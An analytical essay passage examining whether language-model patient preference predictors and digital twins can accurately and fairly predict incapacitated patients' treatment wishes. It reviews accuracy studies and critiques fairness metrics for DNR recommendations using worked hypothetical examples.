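Other researchers have given language models information about individual patients. In an early study, *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations for surrogate and proxy* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues invented 50 patients without capacity, wrote five profiles of each one's values, and had language models recommend for or against treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Short free-text descriptions of the values worked better than questionnaires. Because the patients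 were invented, they had no real wishes to compare with the recommendations, so the ratings don't measure predictive accuracy.

A more direct test would compare a P4's predictions with patients' own answers and check whether surrogates predict better when they see its output. Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose, in an invented example, that 12 patients each answer five questions about treatment. The P4 predicts 48 of the 60 answers correctly (80%), surrogates on their own predict 36 (60%), and surrogates who have seen the P4's output predict 40 (67%).

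If the 60 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 68% to 88% for the P4 and about 47% to 71% for the surrogates. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one patient's five answers are likely to reflect the same values. The P4's lead could therefore be much smaller in a different group of 12 families. If most of the 12 patients studied gave the same answers, predicting the most common answer for everyone might have been nearly as accurate.

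The surrogates' improvement would be only four answers out of 60. Even if the P4's output had led them to correct four wrong answers and change no right ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴), so the result would be compatible with no benefit.

Surrogates could score 48 by copying the P4 every time, but real relatives might not. They may trust their own knowledge of the patient more than the prediction, and they can't know in advance which is more accurate. Their own values might also influence them, as Psychiatric News reported of Nicholas's 2026 experiment, and seeing a prediction might not change that. So a predictor's accuracy may be a poor guide to how well families would decide with its help.

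NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the project page of a Singapore group that includes Earp, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page cites Sim, Foong and colleagues' *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), in which 15 people each worked through five scenarios with an AI agent for advance care planning. If the figure comes from that study, it could represent 65 of 75 decisions. If people see the system's suggestion before they answer, they may simply accept it, which makes agreement easier to achieve than prediction.

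Larger experiments have used simulated patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) used responses from a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways. The options were cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from real patients' responses, and each synthetic patient answered 48 questions. The researchers then showed 28 of a patient's answers to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and had it predict the other 20.

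GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time, or 69.9% when the researchers picked the 28 examples at random. It scored 53% with only five examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten. Adding more examples beyond ten helped little. It did better on questions where the two treatments differed more obviously. Patients are also most likely to agree with each other on those questions, so a rule that always predicted the majority's choice would probably get many of the same answers right.

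In a 2026 poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues looked at differences between individuals. They simulated 605 patients choosing between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long the patient would wait and how long the kidney would work well or poorly. The simulation used a mixed logit model, in which the probability of choosing kidney A over kidney B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)), where V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

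Each x is a feature of the kidney, such as the waiting time, and each β is the weight a patient gives it. Every synthetic patient had their own weights, drawn from distributions estimated from real patients' choices. GPT-4 then predicted one choice per patient. It was right for 75.5% of patients when given one of their other choices, 78.2% when given three and 80.0% when given five.

The increase suggests that GPT-4 learned something about individuals, but four more choices added only 4.5 percentage points. One earlier choice can reveal very little about a patient, so most of the 75.5% must come from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. The synthetic patients were also more consistent than real ones, because each weighed the same three features by the same formula every time. A real patient might refuse a kidney because of something a cousin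 went through, which the formula leaves out.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) got a more discouraging result using real people's choices. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given facts such as the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. Language models given a few of a participant's choices in the prompt did not recover that person's preferences. This shows that a handful of examples may not be enough to personalize a model, though the task concerned fairness between strangers and did not directly test whether a model can predict wishes about one's own care.

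Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers pooled 30 choices from each of 132 people, trained four language models on them and tested the models on ten further choices from each person. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. This offers little support for a P4, because the training examples described the two patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn only what the group tended to prefer. A decision tree, a simple flowchart of questions, scored 77.6% on the same data, slightly more than the best language model.

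In another set of 14 kidney dilemmas in the same paper, people went against the majority only 17.3% of the time. Predicting the most common answer to each dilemma would therefore have been right 82.7% of the time, more often than most of the predictors of treatment choices. The two scores aren't comparable because people agree more on some questions than on others, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing how often the most common answer would have been right on the same questions.

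### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

The Stanford interview study scored its model relative to how often people repeated their own answers. Other researchers who build "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people, make the same adjustment. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a project by Toubia and colleagues that collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly. People repeated about 82% of their answers when asked again, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 87.7%.

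The adjustment is reasonable, but it can make a poor predictor look accurate. If respondents to the Swiss survey would repeat their answer about CPR 80% of the time, always predicting "yes" would have a relative accuracy of 81.5% (0.652 / 0.80). That is not far below the twins' relative accuracy, even though the prediction uses no information about individual respondents.

A predictor can also score higher than a person's own consistency. If someone says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, with each answer independent of the last, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. If everyone in Twin-2K-500 answered yes-or-no questions in this way, a twin with 71.7% accuracy would have reached 80% of the highest possible accuracy, not 87.7%.

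Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with the Twin-2K twins to test whether the twins capture what makes a person different. The twins could reproduce average results but provided little information about which individuals departed from the average. The researchers then chose a study of political attitudes in which knowing each person's party should have made prediction easier. Newer models and richer descriptions of people improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of answers researchers would need from real people.

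Twins can match a population's overall answers while being wrong about many individuals. Suppose 65 of 100 people want CPR and 65 of their twins predict "yes". The total would be correct even if the predictions were assigned to people at random, but only about 54.5% of people would have a twin that matched their own answer (0.65² + 0.35²). S's husband and parents need to know whether she differs from other young women, which is what the twins seem worst at predicting. However, the studies that Wang and colleagues reconstructed weren't about medical treatment, and people may have firmer views about being kept alive than about many questions in behavioral experiments.

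### Testing without a ground truth

All of these scores come from people who still have capacity, or from simulations of them, because nobody can check a prediction about a patient who has lost it. Earp and colleagues argue that every way of deciding for such patients has this problem, including asking relatives, and that the sensible response is to compare the available methods on the same hypothetical cases. This is a reasonable way to rank the methods. But if answers to hypothetical cases are a poor guide to what patients would want, the best method may still be predicting the wrong thing.

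One reason for doubt is that people often answer without knowing the relevant facts. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside a hospital survive, but only 9.3% of respondents in the study by Meier and colleagues chose the correct range of 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for health, education and other characteristics. This association doesn't prove that knowing the odds changed their minds, but in earlier studies where staff told patients the odds before asking, most refused CPR.

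A model trained on the Swiss answers could therefore predict what people say and still recommend something they would refuse after talking to a doctor. If S could decide for herself, her doctors would explain her prospects before asking what she wanted. Substituted judgment calls for the answer she would give after that conversation. The wording of a survey can also influence answers. Meier and colleagues note that their question didn't mention comfort care as an alternative, so some people may have said "yes" to CPR because they thought they would otherwise be abandoned.

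Details of a scenario can also change what people choose. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference over the five scenarios. One of them lowered both the pain and the cost they would accept for treatment from 5 to 1 after a single scenario, and said that "minute nuances" could alter their choice about CPR. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common this is. But if a small detail can reverse a person's answer, a prediction that is correct for one scenario may be wrong for the patient's actual situation.

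Patients' wishes also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A model that perfectly reproduced patients' past statements would therefore be wrong about the current wishes of a substantial minority, as would an advance directive or a relative who remembered those statements accurately.

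Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and question the patients again after any recovery. This would be a much better test than a survey of healthy adults, because the patients would actually be ill and the decision would be near. The second round of questions would still leave out patients who die or never recover, and survivors may be unusually glad to have had treatment.

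### How accurate would be accurate enough?

Earp and colleagues ask how accurate a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) must be before patients and relatives would be willing to use it, and how accurate it must be to justify the cost of building it. They expect to publish findings on the first question. Answering the second requires ethical argument as well as data.

A predictor should at least be more accurate than relatives. Starke's models are, but so is predicting "yes" for every patient. For CPR, hospitals already act on that assumption, since staff normally attempt resuscitation unless there is a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. A predictor can improve on this only by identifying people who would refuse. Its worst error is recommending a DNR order for a patient who would have wanted resuscitation.

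Overall accuracy doesn't reveal how often that happens. Take 1,000 people with the same preferences as the Swiss respondents, so that 652 want CPR and 348 do not. The table compares the current default with two invented models that are both 70.6% accurate:

| | CPR for everyone | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct DNR recommendations | 0 | 60 | 204 |
| Mistaken DNR recommendations | 0 | 6 | 150 |
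| People who would get unwanted CPR | 348 | 288 | 144 |
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the models are equally good and both improve on the default. Many people would consider a mistaken DNR recommendation worse, because the patient dies without a chance of rescue. If it counts twice as much as unwanted CPR, the default scores 348 points of harm, the cautious model 300 and the bold model 444. The bold model would then be worse than no model, even though it is more accurate than both the default and most relatives.

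The accuracy a predictor needs depends on what would happen without it, which errors it makes and how bad those errors are, so no single percentage is enough for every decision. For tube feeding in a vegetative state, there may be no default that everyone accepts, and a modest improvement over a divided family's judgment could be more valuable than the same improvement for CPR.

A family also needs to know how reliable the prediction is for their own relative. A predictor with 70% accuracy might be 95% accurate for some patients and no better than chance for others. If its confidence scores distinguished between these patients, doctors could use the confident predictions and ignore the rest. The kidney simulation by Cheng and colleagues provides a little evidence on this. GPT-4's average stated confidence was 75.6 out of 100 after one earlier choice, almost identical to its accuracy. But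 the averages would also match if the model reported about 76 for every patient, which would not help a family decide whether to trust a particular prediction. In their poster, Cheng and colleagues call for more work on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

### Do the predictions fit real decisions?

Better accuracy may not be enough to make predictors useful in hospitals. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) point out that 18 years after the original proposal, no hospital had adopted one. They blame a "substitutive design fallacy" rather than the technology or the ethics. Developers, they argue, treat a predictor as a more sophisticated advance directive that produces a few general preferences for use in any setting. Like a directive, it then ignores where the decision takes place, how quickly people must make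 it and who is involved.

Their case study is neuro-intensive care, where patients with severe acute brain injuries need urgent decisions. On the first day, S's doctors might have asked whether she would want aggressive treatment despite a very uncertain prognosis. Six months later, the question is whether she would want tube feeding with almost no prospect of recovery. She could consistently say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so a general prediction that she favors life-sustaining treatment would be misleading for the second decision. When a patient's heart stops, nobody has time to consult a predictor and discuss its output with the family, so it would be useful for decisions about CPR only if staff had done so beforehand.

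Ferrario and colleagues are persuasive about the design but less so about the cause of the 18-year delay. Hospitals had no machine-learning predictor to adopt until Starke's paper appeared in 2025, and that one was only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting "yes". Ferrario and colleagues' criticism does suggest a better test than asking healthy people a single question about CPR. Researchers could take them through an illness in stages, stating the prognosis and the time available at each stage, and compare the predictions with their choices as the situation changed.

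## Do the standard fairness tests work for predicted wishes?

A predictor can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group of patients than another. Computer scientists have several tests for this kind of unfairness, developed mainly for decisions about loans, jobs and bail. Ahmad applies the best-known ones to DNR decisions and argues that they are not enough, because an AI surrogate stands in for a patient and should represent that patient's values faithfully. This conclusion is sound, even though several of Ahmad's objections to particular tests are mistaken.

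To compare the tests, suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, all without decision-making capacity. In group A, 400 would want a DNR order, and in group B, 200 would. Suppose also that these are the patients' real wishes and that doctors follow every recommendation.

In the formulas below, G is the patient's group. Y is 1 if the patient would want a DNR order and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the predictor recommends one. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of patients in group A for whom the predictor recommends a DNR order.

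### Equal recommendation rates

Demographic parity requires the predictor to recommend DNR orders at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A perfect predictor fails this test, because it recommends DNR orders for 40% of A and 20% of B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise the same objection about loans in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If two groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a predictor that identifies exactly who will repay.

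To satisfy parity, the hospital could require the predictor to recommend DNR orders for 30% of the patients in each group. Even if the predictor correctly identified every patient's wish, it would have to leave out 100 people in A who wanted a DNR order, and they would get unwanted CPR. It would also have to recommend DNR orders for 100 people in B who didn't want them.

Parity is easier to defend when a decision distributes something everyone wants, such as a job. A DNR order benefits only a patient who wants one, so giving DNR orders to both groups at the same rate does not in itself help either group.

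Ahmad also criticizes parity, warning that equalizing the rates without understanding why they differ risks "moral homogenization". Oddly, Ahmad's own list of checks for systems in use includes a parity gap of less than 5%. The perfect predictor has a gap of 20 percentage points. To reduce it to 5, the hospital would have to make errors for 150 patients, by withdrawing correct recommendations in A or adding wrong ones in B.

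A very bad predictor could pass the same check. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed that parity can hold even when individuals are treated in blatantly unfair ways. If the predictor recommended DNR orders for 300 randomly chosen patients in each group, there would be no gap between the groups, but 420 of the 600 recommendations would be wrong.

A parity gap can still show when a predictor needs investigating, and the hospital can measure it without knowing Y, which these patients can no longer tell anyone. But the hospital should compare the gap with the difference in the groups' wishes, not with a fixed 5%. If a survey of people with capacity found a 20-point difference in wishes, and the predictor's recommendations differed by 35 points, somebody should find out why. Ahmad calls for audits that distinguish bias from real differences.

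### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that compare only people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires the predictor to find the same share of the people who want a DNR order in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds a requirement for the people who want CPR. Mistaken DNR recommendations must be equally common among them in both groups:

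P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A perfect predictor passes both tests. Equal opportunity is a poor fit on its own, because Hardt and colleagues designed it for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. If Y = 1 means wanting a DNR order, equal opportunity doesn't protect patients who want CPR, though they have at least as strong a claim to a correct prediction as patients who want the order.

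Suppose a predictor satisfies equalized odds. In each group, it recommends a DNR order for 80% of the people who want one and, mistakenly, for 20% of those who want CPR. In A, 320 of its 440 DNR recommendations are correct (73%), compared with 160 of 320 (50%) in B. A family in B therefore has much less reason to trust a DNR recommendation, even though the error rates are equal.

Ahmad considers metrics that treat the two errors symmetrically "ethically inadequate", because a mistaken DNR recommendation is worse than unwanted CPR. This is a fair criticism of accuracy, which counts every error the same. But equalized odds compares the rate of each error across groups, without weighing one error against the other. Hardt and colleagues' method also lets developers choose how heavily to penalize each error, then pick the predictor with the lowest expected penalty among those that pass the test.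 Developers can therefore follow Ahmad's remedy of penalizing mistaken DNR recommendations more heavily and still satisfy equalized odds.

A better objection is that equal error rates can be equally bad. The random predictor that passed the parity check satisfies equalized odds too.

### Why the tests conflict

Calibration addresses the problem that families in B face. Many predictors produce a score S, the estimated probability that the patient wants a DNR order. The score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the patients who score 0.7 want a DNR order, in A and in B alike:

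P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated score cannot also have balanced errors unless the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Errors are balanced when people who want a DNR order have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who want CPR.

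The core of the proof is short. Call the two averages m₁ (for people who want a DNR order) and m₀ (for people who want CPR). If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p:

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, so m₀ = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − m₁)

In A, p is 0.4 and m₀ is about 0.67 × (1 − m₁). In B, p is 0.2 and m₀ is 0.25 × (1 − m₁). Both equations can hold only if m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means the score is always right.

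Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a matching formula for yes-or-no recommendations:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people wanting CPR who get a mistaken DNR recommendation. PPV is the share of DNR recommendations that are right, and TPR is the share of people wanting DNR who get that recommendation. If PPV in B were 73%, as in A, and TPR were still 80%, the false positive rate in B would have to be 7.5%. B would then have 60 mistaken recommendations instead of 160, but the error rates in A and B would no longer be equal.

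These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica found that 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains that both claims could be true because the base rate of rearrest was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

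*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together unless the score is perfect or carries no information. It also proves that passing a finite list of tests never certifies fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further test will fail. That standard seems too strict for predicted wishes, because it counts any difference between the groups as potentially unfair, and two groups of patients may want different things.

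How severe the conflict is depends on accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and derive this relationship:

error imbalance + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

The first two terms are weighted sums over all patients. The last term is A's share of the people who want a DNR order minus its share of the people who want CPR, or 400/600 − 600/1,400 ≈ 0.24. Developers can't change that number. If they reduce the error imbalance without improving accuracy, miscalibration rises by the same amount, but halving the mean squared error halves the total of the two. Unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the sums, so a small total doesn't guarantee fairness. But the best CPR predictor is only about 70% accurate, so making predictions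 more accurate would probably improve fairness more than adjusting the existing ones.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way around the conflict. It shows that a score can be calibrated while the yes-or-no recommendations that accompany it have equal error rates, and demonstrates this on COMPAS. With accurate scores, though, this generally requires a different cutoff for each group, which Long argues is unfair in itself. A single cutoff produces more false positives in the group with the higher base rate, which here is A. To equalize the rates, doctors would have to lower the cutoff in B or raise it in A. They might then recommend a DNR order for a patient in B but not for a patient in A who was equally likely to want one.

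In the version where recommendations are right 73% of the time in both groups, lowering B's cutoff until its false positive rate reached 20% would add 100 mistaken DNR recommendations. It would find some of the 40 wishes the predictor had missed in B but wouldn't help anyone in A. Long's objection is convincing here, provided the scores are accurate.

Unequal error rates are weak evidence that a predictor is faulty. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups when the groups themselves differ. They recommend adjusting for those differences before comparing performance. For example, researchers could reweight the patients so that both groups had the same mix of ages, then investigate any gap that remained.

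### Comparing individual patients

Group averages give no protection to a particular patient. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that a predictor should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how much patients x and y differ in ways that matter to the decision, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability that x would get each recommendation, and D is the distance between M(x) and M(y). If d is 0.1 and one patient has a 70% chance of a DNR recommendation, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A strict cutoff breaks this rule, because patients with scores of 79% and 81% can get opposite recommendations. Showing families the score itself would avoid this problem.

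Ahmad objects that two patients with the same illness may reason differently, one from personal autonomy and the other from religious duty, so treating them alike would be "moral erasure". That is true if the similarity measure d covers only their medical condition. But Dwork and colleagues want a measure that suits the task and that the public can debate and revise, so for predicted wishes it should include values. Ahmad recommends something similar, adding recorded spiritual preferences to the data. A harder problem is that developers can't measure how similar two patients' wishes would be unless they can already predict those wishes.

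Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each patient with an imagined version of the same patient who belongs to the other group:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

X is everything else in the patient's record, and Ŷ(G←B) is the recommendation the patient would have received as a member of B. The same condition applies to patients actually in B.

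In this test, Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what group membership does not cause. If belonging to B had made a patient more religious or more wary of hospitals, those facts would change along with the group. Ahmad instead describes the test as changing a patient's race while holding everything else constant, and objects that identity can't be separated from lived experience in that way.

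This answers Ahmad's objection, but it means that even a perfect predictor fails the test if group membership influences what patients want. Kusner and colleagues accept that result for loans, because a default may result from discrimination that a lender shouldn't compound. It is much harder to accept for substituted judgment, which aims to follow the patient's wish whatever shaped it. Ahmad prefers path-specific fairness, which allows group membership to influence predictions in some ways but not others.

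Developers can still run the cruder test that Ahmad describes, in which they change only the group label in a record and check whether the recommendation changes. This shows whether the label itself affects the output, but it misses indirect effects. For example, a clinic that mainly serves group A might enter "comfort care discussed" on every chart by default. A model might treat the phrase as evidence of a patient's wish, and changing the label would not reveal the mistake.

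### Setting a cutoff when the harms are unequal

A hospital also has to decide how probable a DNR wish must be before the predictor recommends an order. Let p now be the probability that an individual patient wants one, and suppose that a mistaken DNR recommendation is k times as bad as unwanted CPR. Recommending the order has an expected harm of k(1 − p), and not recommending it has an expected harm of p. The recommendation is better when

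k(1 − p) < p, which means p > k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the cutoff is 50%. If k is 4, the cutoff is 4/5, or 80%.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a test or model is worth using. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The patient's own attitude determines the ratio in that example, but an AI surrogate's developers would have to estimate k for patients who can no longer express it, or choose it for them.

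With k = 4, the predictors in the example do the following amounts of harm, counting each case of unwanted CPR as 1:

| | Mistaken DNR recommendations (A / B) | Unwanted CPR (A / B) | Harm in A | Harm in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR for everyone | 0 / 0 | 400 / 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 30% rate in both groups | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Equal error rates | 120 / 160 | 80 / 40 | 560 | 680 |

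Forcing parity on a predictor that could identify every patient's wish leaves group B worse off than having no predictor. The predictor with equal error rates does about twice as much harm as giving everyone CPR. Its recommendations were right 73% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. Both rates are below the 80% cutoff, so doctors should not have followed any of its recommendations.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes a test that would catch this. Researchers calculate the net benefit of a model in each group, compare it with the situation before the model was introduced, and try to improve the result for the group that benefits least. For DNR recommendations, the formula is

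net benefit = (correct recommendations − k × mistaken recommendations) / number of patients

With equal error rates and k = 4, net benefit is −0.16 in group A and −0.48 in group B, so the predictor harms both groups, and harms B three times as much as A.

### When one group's records are thin

A high cutoff prevents mistaken DNR recommendations, but it can leave a whole group without any benefit. Suppose the hospital has detailed records for group A and very little information about group B. In A, 250 patients score 88%, and 220 of them want a DNR order. The other 750 score 24%. In B, the model can't tell patients apart, so it gives everyone the group's base rate of 20%.

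These scores are calibrated in both groups, and the hospital applies the same 80% cutoff to everyone. But nobody in group B has a score that high, so all 200 people in B who don't want CPR are given CPR. The same would happen with any data that kept every score in B below 80%. Net benefit is 0.10 in A and zero in B.

The predictor fails equal opportunity because it identifies 55% of the patients in A who would want a DNR order and none of those in B. If we compare only false positives, B seems to be the favored group, since it has no mistaken DNR recommendations and A has 30.

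Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that calibration is only a weak guarantee of fairness. Their example is a bank that judges applicants by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated even if it refuses loans to creditworthy people from minority groups who live in poorer areas.

Lowering the cutoff for B would not help. At a cutoff of 20%, doctors would recommend a DNR order for all 1,000 patients, and 800 of those recommendations would be wrong. The hospital needs more information about the patients in B.

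### Is unwanted CPR the lesser harm?

How much the 200 people in B lose depends on how bad unwanted CPR is. Ahmad considers it the less serious error because doctors and relatives can still review the decision, whereas a mistaken DNR order can deny treatment irreversibly. A majority of the US Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Cruzan* (1990). Nancy Cruzan, like S, was in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted to end her tube feeding. The majority allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have agreed, reasoning that a wrong decision to continue treatment might eventually be corrected but a wrong decision to withdraw it could not.

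The argument is strong for tube feeding, which a family can reconsider later. It is weaker for CPR, because doctors can also reconsider a DNR order while the patient's heart is still beating. After resuscitating someone, they can withdraw life support, but they can't undo the chest compressions, the time in intensive care or any brain damage. A mistaken DNR order also usually deprives the patient of only a chance of survival, which is often small for older patients.

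Survival may also leave a patient in a condition they would have wanted to avoid. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* cites studies from several cultures in which people, including physicians, considered a persistent vegetative state worse than death, though it cautions that they may not have meant this literally.

*Does context matter?* estimated how people in three countries valued a range of health states. UK respondents valued 12.2% of the states as worse than being dead, and this rose to 24.6% when the scenario gave them three months to live with limited support. The figures were higher in Australia (15.5% and 32.5%) and lower in Ireland (5.3% and 14.7%).

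If a patient is likely to survive only in a state they consider worse than death, k could be less than 1, which would put the cutoff below 50%. For someone with a good chance of full recovery, k could be far more than 4. Using a single value of k for the whole hospital would therefore be wrong for many patients, and that value can determine which group benefits. With k = 2, the predictor with equal error rates would reduce harm in group A from 400 to 320 but increase it in group B from 200 to 360.

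### Which tests are worth running?

*KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical models, measures parity, equalized odds and calibration together and lets the hospital decide which violations are unacceptable. For predicted wishes, calibration within groups should come first, because a family that sees a score of 80% needs the prediction to be right for about 80% of patients like their relative who get that score. The hospital should then calculate net benefit in each group for several plausible values of k and compare it with the net benefit of giving everyone CPR.

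Equal opportunity and equalized odds are more useful for diagnosing problems than as targets to meet. A large gap between groups in the share of wishes correctly identified can reveal a group whose records contain too little information, and a gap in mistaken DNR recommendations shows where to look for the most dangerous errors. Parity gaps can alert a hospital to changes once the predictor is in use. Individual and counterfactual fairness help in thinking about what information a model should not use, but testing them properly would require an agreed measure of similarity or a causal model of how group membership shapes people's wishes.

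Calibration, net benefit and both error-rate tests also depend on Y being recorded correctly. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term "label bias" for errors in the recorded outcome. *KAISEN* cites a well-known case in which an algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs and gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were comparably ill. Suppose the charts in group B record only 120 of the 200 wishes for a DNR order. A model that reproduced the charts perfectly would pass calibration and equalized odds when scored against them, but 80 people would still get unwanted CPR.

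This is the best support for Ahmad's claim that formal tests are insufficient, since none of them can detect a wish that nobody recorded correctly. Ahmad would judge AI surrogates by "moral attunement", which includes adjusting to changes in a patient's values and being subject to outside oversight. But hospitals can't measure attunement directly. To find out whether a predictor represents patients in both groups faithfully, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the answers of people in each group who still have capacity, not with their charts.

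## Whose wishes would be predicted badly?

If 80% of a group of patients want CPR, predicting "yes" for all of them is 80% accurate and wrong about every patient who would refuse. Those patients may not share an age, a religion or an ethnic background, so standard fairness tests, which compare error rates between groups, could miss these errors.

The majority can be even larger in cases like S's. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over. One question asked them to imagine that an accident, stroke or heart attack had left them without capacity and that doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. In response, 94.6% said they would forgo all life-prolonging measures. A predictor that always gave this answer would be wrong about roughly 36 of the 667, who could die as a result.

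Suppose S is one of the exceptions. If the Swiss figures applied to her, the odds that she wanted treatment would start at about 1 to 17.5. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability to 50% would take evidence 17.5 times as common among people who want treatment as among people who don't. One clear message asking to be kept alive might be enough, but it would take 11 independent clues if each were only 1.3 times as common among people who want treatment. In an evenly divided group, one of these weak clues would raise the probability above 50%.

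Using the base rate is sound, because a predictor that ignored it would make more mistakes overall. But it means people with unusual wishes have to leave far more evidence than everyone else to be predicted correctly, and few of them would know that.

### Do personal data help?

A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is supposed to catch such exceptions. Critics fear that it would predict common views instead, and Earp and colleagues reply that only testing can show how much it would do this. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a large non-medical test of this kind. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 project to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept a hiring algorithm. The language model GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, using that person's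 answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
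|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers scored 0.629, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general tend to say. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not change accuracy significantly. It did improve the correlation, which is probably the better guide to what personal data contribute, because developers could correct a twin that always answered one point too high. But a correlation of 0.197 is weak, because it means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

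The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to the person's own (0.252), and closest to those of a model given only demographic facts (0.132). Critics of the P4 feared this kind of fallback to generic answers, and the twins' answers also showed some demographic stereotyping.

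Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the project's data, but none achieved a correlation above 0.232. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None was a P4 fine-tuned on one person's messages. The earlier questions covered personality, reasoning and economic choices, and questions about illness and dependence might reveal more about treatment wishes. But the twins did worse on subjects where people feel pressure to give a socially acceptable answer, and being a burden on one's family may well be one of them.

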